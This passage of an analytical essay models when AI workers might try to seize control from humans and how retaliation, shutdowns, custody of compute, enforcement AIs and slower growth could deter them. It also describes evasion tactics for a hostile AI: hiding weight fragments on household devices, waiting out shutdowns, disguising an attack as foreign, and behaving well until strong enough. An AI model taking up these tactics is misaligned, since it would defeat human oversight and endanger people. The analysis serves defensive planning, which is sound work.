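Filan replied that people would protect computers better as the computers became more valuable. Assadi doubted this because people have spent less effort protecting each computer over time. Early machines sat in locked rooms, while he has dropped his own computer many times. But a data center worth billions of dollars is more like the early machines than a laptop, and AI workers who already had custody of one could spend years making it harder to destroy.

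### Why humans might not carry out the threat

Humans also have to decide whether retaliation is worth its cost. Let H be what they would lose in a successful seizure, and K the harm that retaliation would do to them. If retaliation lowers the workers' chance of success from q to q′, humans gain by using it only if

(q − q′)H > K

Suppose that H is 100 and that retaliation would cut the workers' chance of success from 50 to 10 percent. Retaliation would then be worth up to 40 units to humans. If it would also cut off power and water for much of the country, a loss of 70 units, humans would do better not to retaliate. Workers who could estimate these numbers would conclude that the threat to retaliate was a bluff. The result would be different if humans expected the workers to kill them as well as rob them, because H would be far larger.

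Some of the most drastic options would do enormous harm and would be unlikely to work. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. His scenario was an AI that had spread across the world and threatened the government's survival and human welfare on a huge scale.

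Nuclear explosions in space would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, which may be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large computing facilities may have similar protection.

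The strongest part of each pulse would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

The pulse might therefore spare many data centers while wrecking the power grid, whose long lines pick up more of its energy. An AI with backups or shielded robots could recover while humans struggled without electricity or communications. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and launch their own weapons. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to hold, especially worldwide.

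An internet shutdown could stop an AI from spreading or coordinating its copies online, but it would not remove the copies. One approach, disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, would require controlling nearly all the largest network companies at once, many of them outside the United States.

Another option is to shut down the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks this might be more feasible because nine of the twelve organizations that run those servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep many name lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

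Officials could also try to disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some. Humans would then have to organize a search for the remaining copies without the internet.

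**AI against AI.** Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are still highly speculative. The restrictions needed to keep a hunter/killer AI under human control might also prevent it from winning.

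The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since humans could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal what it could from scattered devices. AI workers who already ran the data centers would have that advantage instead. They might also persuade the hunter to join them.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective way to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that countries should plan joint responses before a crisis. His paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, which could do far less harm. Its findings are therefore a reason to act before the workers spread, while local measures could still stop them.

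### How long humans could bear a shutdown

The harm from a shutdown would grow each day it lasted. Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains rely on digital networks, so an interruption of several days could cause severe shortages. A widespread power outage could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Cold countries would be especially vulnerable if they lost their gas supply in winter.

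Humans could not safely restore the networks and power until they had dealt with the AI. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher argues, the danger would be almost as great as before the shutdown. He describes an AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many household devices. A small program on those devices monitors the news for signs that the emergency is over, then puts the AI back together. Replacing all the affected hardware would be the surest remedy, but very expensive.

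AI workers could exploit this by waiting. Suppose a shutdown harms humans by 10 units immediately and another 5 each week, and humans are willing to bear a total of 40. They can sustain the shutdown for six weeks. Dormant workers lose little by waiting until the seventh week, unless humans have found the hidden copies by then.

### What happened in RAND's exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to respond to an imaginary crisis of this kind. They ran the two-hour exercise four times, with different participants playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts.

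As the exercise opened, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, and their motives were unknown.

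In every run, participants wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but they rated the government's ability to do this as poor. They didn't know which systems they could shut down separately, which were most vulnerable, or how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society. They asked for backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and for a detailed plan prepared before any crisis.

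The participants also had trouble choosing a response before they knew who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to stop it from spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult. AI workers could take advantage of this by making their first attack look like the work of a foreign government.

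Fear of further attacks made participants in the exercise more willing to take aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. This is some evidence that fear of side effects would not stop leaders from acting. But the participants did not have to live with the consequences, and the exercise did not test whether real officials would order such measures.

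The public might also act without orders. Some participants thought the government might encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response. AI workers would have to consider this too, since a government's promise not to retaliate would not bind everyone with access to a data center.

### Preparing society so that the threat is believable

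If people could get through a shutdown without great harm, leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for a shutdown would also help deter a hostile AI by making the threat more credible. He gives priority to food, medicines and backup power. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no country has acted on their findings.

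In the example above, humans would gain 40 units by retaliating but lose 70. Suppose that stored food, backup power and manual controls at water plants reduce the loss to 30. Retaliating would then leave humans better off. If the workers understood this, their estimate of the chance of retaliation could rise from near zero to near 100 percent. The break-even chance would rise from 6 to 20 percent for workers on a subsistence wage, and from 43 to 75 percent for well-paid ones.

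Most of these preparations would be useful whatever the workers intended, since they would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. But the workers would have to believe the preparations were real. A food stockpile that AI workers manage and deliver would not convince them that people could eat without their help. A public drill in which a city ran for several days without AI would be much better evidence.

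Humans could instead make retaliation automatic, so that no leader could hesitate. For many accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cutoffs like the ones that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. If an automatic system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty years would be 26 percent. He does not rule out automatic cutoffs with extreme thresholds, in case an AI had made it impossible for people to act.

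For other cases, he suggests measures that become more severe as the danger grows. Leaders should use each measure only when the incident threatens about as much harm as the measure would cause. This would prevent them from cutting off a country's power over a minor incident, but it would also let careful workers get around the threat. If humans would lose 30 units in a shutdown, workers who took 10 at a time could expect humans not to order one. Deterring small thefts requires less harmful responses, such as pausing only the workers involved.

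### Whether AIs would stop trusting one another's property

A seizure that left every machine intact could still hurt the AI workers if it destroyed trust in property. Assadi argues that AIs who feared being robbed next would have less reason to work and invest, leaving less for any of them to buy.

Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

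He also points to War Communism in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade. Lenin expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within six months. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output instead fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the populations of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. Lenin gave up the policy within a few years. Some of this collapse must have been due to the First World War and the civil war that followed, so the figures overstate the effect of taking property.

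Lost trust counts as damage in the break-even rule. If it destroyed 40 percent of what victorious workers would otherwise have, their break-even chance would rise from 6 to 10 percent if W is 5, and from 43 to 71 percent if W is 60. Like other damage, lost trust deters workers least when they have little to lose, which is one reason Assadi wants AIs to have wages and property.

Filan objected that humans would not be in the same position as Alaskans. Alaskans work, trade and could fight back, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. AIs with jobs might not see themselves in humans who produced nothing. Assadi again replied that AIs become obsolete too, so any AI that expects better ones to replace it has a reason to oppose a rule that the useless lose their property.

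Filan then asked about AIs so capable that they would never become obsolete, in a case where they did 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought that robbing humans might frighten the weaker AIs into striking or demanding higher wages. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured machines. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy those machines first, and that small, cheap AIs might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work.

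Filan's objection has some historical support. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States broke earlier treaties by removing the Cherokees and other tribes from their lands. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans by making other tribes less willing to trust their offers. But white Americans went on buying land and investing among themselves. People can apparently rob a group they regard as outsiders without losing much confidence that their own property is safe.

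Assadi thinks this is less likely when both groups have long lived under the same laws, as humans and AIs would if AI joined the economy gradually. He also warns that denying rights to all AIs would make "AIs against humans" a more natural way to divide the world. AI workers who own nothing and whose owners can delete them at will already have good reason to see humans as outsiders.

The argument from trust is much weaker under full coordination, as Assadi accepts, because property rights exist to solve coordination problems. Workers who act as one agent can decide together which machines each will use. They don't need the prospect of profit to work, and none of them expects the others to rob it. They would therefore lose nothing from distrusting each other, and the break-even chance for workers on a subsistence wage would fall back to 6 percent.

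Distrust among outsiders might still hurt the workers. Foreign chipmakers, human technicians and separately trained AIs could refuse to deal with known thieves, or demand payment in advance. The workers might also fear the stronger AIs that could make them obsolete. Unless they could ensure that every future AI shared their aims, they would have a reason to avoid setting an example that those AIs might follow.

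## Repeating the assessment as AI workers grow in number and ability

Any estimate of the workers' chance of success applies only to a particular time. Developers keep adding chips and releasing more capable models, so restraints that would hold in December 2026 might fail a year later. Anyone who relies on these restraints needs to know how fast the workforce is growing and how that growth affects each one.

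### How quickly the workers are improving

To measure a model's ability, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software work. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at the same pace would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

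METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. The tasks are also self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

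Models do much worse on ordinary work than METR's measure suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from that measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about a year and a half of progress at METR's rate, but Naam finds the gap is growing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

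Judgment also lags behind coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful, though the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

AI workers would need both technical skill and strategic judgment to seize control. Developers can train technical skill on millions of tasks like stealing a password, where a worker finds out at once whether it succeeded. Nobody can practice judging when to strike or whether a government would give in. Technical barriers may therefore weaken sooner than restraints that depend on how people would react.

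Progress may also be speeding up because AI workers do more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks research done by AI probably explains most of the increase.

### How many workers the chips could run

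In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. For example, 10^30 operations would run about 300 million copies for a year if each used 10^14 operations per second. The estimate depended on guesses about how much computing human-level AI would need.

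*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the supply of hardware instead. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. Li and Bye estimate the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, then multiply it by the number of agents each chip could run. They count one continuously running session of a model as an agent.

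They found that this hardware, running today's most capable models, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, about 33 million to 167 million agents could supply those hours. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

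The total is close to Karnofsky's, but it is for today's models, which cannot yet do everything a person can. Much of the hardware is also still to come, and the estimate assumes that all of it runs agents. If only a fifth of it did, there would be about 7 million to 33 million of the most capable agents, so the ten million workers in earlier examples are realistic for the near future.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It can't yet tell whether growth is slowing further. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips suit this work better.

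| What is growing | Growth in a year | Time to double | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that models complete half the time | About 10 times | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | About 5.5 months | Li, November 2026 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | About 3.3 times | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

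There may not be enough paid work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A glut of agents would push their pay down toward the cost of running them, leaving them with less to lose as their numbers grew.

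### Keeping the enforcement force up to date

At the earlier ratio of 20 officers per thousand workers, 33 million to 167 million workers would need about 0.7 million to 3.3 million AI officers. The officers would run on the same chips as the workers, and a glut of those chips would make them cheaper, because there would be little other paid work to run on them.

The ratio of officers to workers might also have to rise. Officers might have to watch the messages between workers, and ten times as many workers would form about a hundred times as many pairs that could exchange messages. If the officers' work grew in proportion to the number of pairs, the force would need one officer for every five workers instead of one for every fifty.

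Keeping the officers as capable as the workers is harder than adding more of them. Humans need time to test a new model's loyalty before adding it to the force. If that takes six months, METR's trend implies that the newest officers can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest workers can. If it takes a year, they can handle tasks only a tenth as long. Commanders would be tempted to skip some of the tests.

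Officers don't have to match the workers at everything, though. Guarding a locked room or refusing an unsigned request may stay easy however clever the workers become. Humans could also give officers more computing time for each decision. These advantages would help least in investigations, where officers have to work out what a more capable group is planning.

### How growth weakens custody

Inspectors can cover more compute each year and still see a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's list of data centers covered about 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. If inspectors started with that share and covered 50 percent more compute each year, while total compute grew 2.6 times a year, their share would fall to 25 percent after one year and 15 percent after two.

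Hidden sites would also become more useful to the workers. The capacity to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much as compute did, so a stolen batch of the newest chips could run more workers than an older batch with the same computing power. A workforce that lost most of its machines could switch to a less capable model that needs less compute per copy. In Li and Bye's estimates, the same hardware runs at least eleven times as many copies of the less capable model.

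Growth makes inspection easier in one way, because much of it happens in large data centers, and a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. The size of the largest data center has doubled faster than chip sales have.

Physical custody depends more on who does the maintenance. Each robot that can change a pump and each AI system that can run a control room removes a reason to keep a person on site. Companies would make these changes one at a time to save money, and might not notice when the last employee who could run the cooling by hand left.

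### Shutting down workers that society needs

A shutdown hurts people more as they come to rely on AI workers. In the earlier example, humans could sustain a shutdown for six weeks. If greater dependence doubled both the immediate and the weekly harm, they could sustain it for only two, and dormant workers would have much less time to wait.

Checking false alarms would also take more people. Ten million AI workers needed more than 200 checkers on duty. With 4.6-fold growth each year, they would need nearly 1,000 after one year and about 4,400 after two.

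Growth in the number of AI workers mainly makes people less willing to order a shutdown. The shutdown need not get technically harder, because revoking a million accounts can take one command, just as revoking a thousand can.

### Damage that the workers can repair

In the earlier example, retaliation against chips and power plants was certain. It destroyed 60 units of what the workers wanted and raised the break-even chance to 20 percent for those on a subsistence wage.

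Once the workers could rebuild alone, they would lose only the output they missed while rebuilding. If that loss were worth 10 units instead of 60, their break-even chance would fall to about 7 percent. For well-paid workers, it would fall from 75 to 46 percent. Retaliation could still deter both groups if rebuilding took so long that other AIs or surviving humans could defeat them before they finished.

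### Recalculating the example

In the original example, the workers had a 30 percent chance of beating each of three independent barriers. Small increases in that chance greatly raise q, their overall chance of success.

| Chance of beating each barrier | Chance of beating all three |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 35% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

Workers on a subsistence wage would break even on a seizure if its chance of success, q, were about 5.9 percent. With three independent barriers, q would exceed that once the workers' chance of getting past each one rose above 39 percent. If that chance were 50 percent, q would be 12.5 percent, about twice the break-even level. A fourth independent barrier of the same strength would lower q to 6.25 percent, still slightly above break-even, and a fifth would lower it to about 3 percent.

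If humans would certainly retaliate, the break-even chance starts at 20 percent. Weaker barriers alone would not make a seizure worthwhile, because they raise q only from 2.7 to 12.5 percent. The ability to rebuild alone would not either, because it lowers the break-even chance only to 7 percent, which is still above 2.7. With both changes, a seizure would be worthwhile, because q would be 12.5 percent and the break-even chance 7 percent. If one team reviewed the barriers and another reviewed the cost of conflict, each could correctly conclude that the change it studied was not enough to cause a seizure.

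Both changes could easily happen in the same few years, since more capable robots would weaken custody and help the workers rebuild. So even barriers that are independent at a given time can all weaken together as AI improves.

### Why calm is weak evidence

Workers who expect to grow stronger may gain by delaying an attack. With q at 12.5 percent, an attack now is worth about 10.6 units to workers on a subsistence wage, about twice the 5 units they get from peace. If they expect q to reach 50 percent in two years, an attack then would be worth 42.5 units. They would do better to wait unless they thought humans were at least 75 percent likely to stop them in the meantime.

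A hostile workforce could therefore behave well even after a seizure had become worthwhile. Suppose we initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the workers are hostile. If hostile workers had a 50 percent chance of rebelling each year, five years without a rebellion would reduce our estimate to less than 1 percent. If hostile workers would wait at least five years, those five years would leave it at 20 percent.

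Because developers replace their models every few months, a hostile AI whose successors won't share its aims must act soon or lose its chance, even if it is likely to fail. Peaceful behavior is therefore better evidence that a model in this position isn't hostile, and failed attempts would warn humans. But AI workers who help to train their successors might pass on their aims, which would let them wait through many generations. Their peaceful behavior would then be weaker evidence.

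### When humans want to act first

Humans who foresee a powerful AI workforce may want to stop it while they still can. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its declining rival may attack now, mainly because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept. Fearon applied this to German leaders in 1914, who expected Russia's army to become much stronger within a few years.

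Robert Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that several causes of war share a mechanism. When power shifts far and fast enough, nothing the rising side can offer today makes up for what the declining side will lose.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and a war between humans and AI workers would permanently destroy a fifth of that. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, so they can expect 0.9 × 80, or 72 units a year, from fighting. In a year, their chance will fall to 40 percent. The AI workers could then expect 0.6 × 80, or 48 units a year, from fighting and would reject any settlement that gave them less, so humans could get at most 52 units a year by settling.

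Humans could expect 72 units a year from fighting now. The workers could offer them all 100 units in the first year, but humans would get only 52 a year after that, so those who look more than about two and a half years ahead would do better to fight. Humans would accept a promise of 72 units every year, but the workers would have no reason to keep it once they were strong.

War benefits patient humans only if their chance of winning falls by more than 25 percentage points. Above that threshold, the fall multiplied by the 80 units that survive a war exceeds the 20 units that the war destroys. If their chance fell only from 90 to 80 percent, humans could keep up to 84 units a year in peace and would have no reason to fight.

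Small concessions can shift power too. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give up a few small islands that Stalin wanted to defend Leningrad, because they would have strengthened the Soviet Union for its next demand. A company that lets AI workers run a power plant might face the same problem. The plant may be worth little compared with all human property, but controlling it could help the workers take the rest.

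Acting first is much less attractive when humans aren't sure that the workers are hostile. If friendly workers would leave humans with 95 units a year, humans who look far ahead would gain from fighting only if they thought the workers were more than about 53 percent likely to use their strength against humans. Acting first might also provoke the war that humans feared, as a planned shutdown might.

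### How humans could make growth safer

States can't usually control how fast a rival grows, but humans decide how many chips and robots to buy. In the example above, if the shift in power took ten years instead of one, humans could receive up to 100 units a year for ten years. Fighting now would then be worthwhile only for people who looked more than 24 years ahead. Slower growth would also give humans time to learn whether the AI workers were friendly.

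No single group of humans decides how many chips to buy. A company that buys fewer may lose customers to one that buys more, and countries face the same pressure. Buying fewer chips would also do little to limit software improvements, which can make existing AI workers more capable overnight. Competing buyers might still accept a limit that applied to all of them, especially if they could check that the others were complying.

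More capable AI does not automatically mean more successful attacks, because defenders improve too. They can use the newest models to find weaknesses in their own systems, often before attackers have anything as capable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best freely downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months of polling can't show much about a future revolt, and AI workers inside a leading developer would not have to wait for downloadable models to catch up.

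Gradual integration might also give the workers more to lose. If humans transferred 6 of their 100 units to workers on a subsistence wage, peace would be worth 11 to the workers. A successful seizure would still leave them with 85, so their break-even chance of success would rise to 13 percent, just enough to deter them when q is 12.5 percent. At a q of 50 percent, humans would have to transfer about 38 units. The transfer needed is therefore smallest while the workers are weak, and humans would have to keep raising the workers' share as q rose.

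### Signs that a restraint is weakening

Reviewers could track a few measures for each restraint and pay most attention to how they change.

| Restraint | What to measure | Sign of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement AI | Months between the release of a worker model and the approval of an officer model that can match it | The gap grows, or commanders skip loyalty tests to close it |
| Control of compute | Share of sites that staff can run by hand in an unannounced test | More sites fail, or only one or two people at each site know how |
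| Shutdown | How long hospitals, banks and water systems cope in a practice pause | They cope for less time at each practice, or managers ask for exemptions |
| Cost of conflict | How much output mines, power plants and robot factories lose when their people leave | The loss falls below 100 percent, especially in several linked industries |

Reviewers should collect the figures themselves, since AI workers who compiled them could hide the trend. Reviewers also need access to what developers know. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the published report. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind them.

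An annual review would be too slow. At recent rates, the capacity to run agents would grow 4.6 times between reviews, and the length of tasks they can complete would grow about ten times. Reviews after each doubling of the workforce would come every five or six months, with an extra one whenever a developer released a much more capable model or a company handed AI control of a power plant.

Reviewers also have to allow for the time repairs take. If the workers' chance of beating each barrier starts at 30 percent and rises by 5 percentage points a year, it will pass 39 percent in about 21 months. If training technicians and installing manual controls takes 18 months, humans have to start within the first three months, when q is still about 3 percent.
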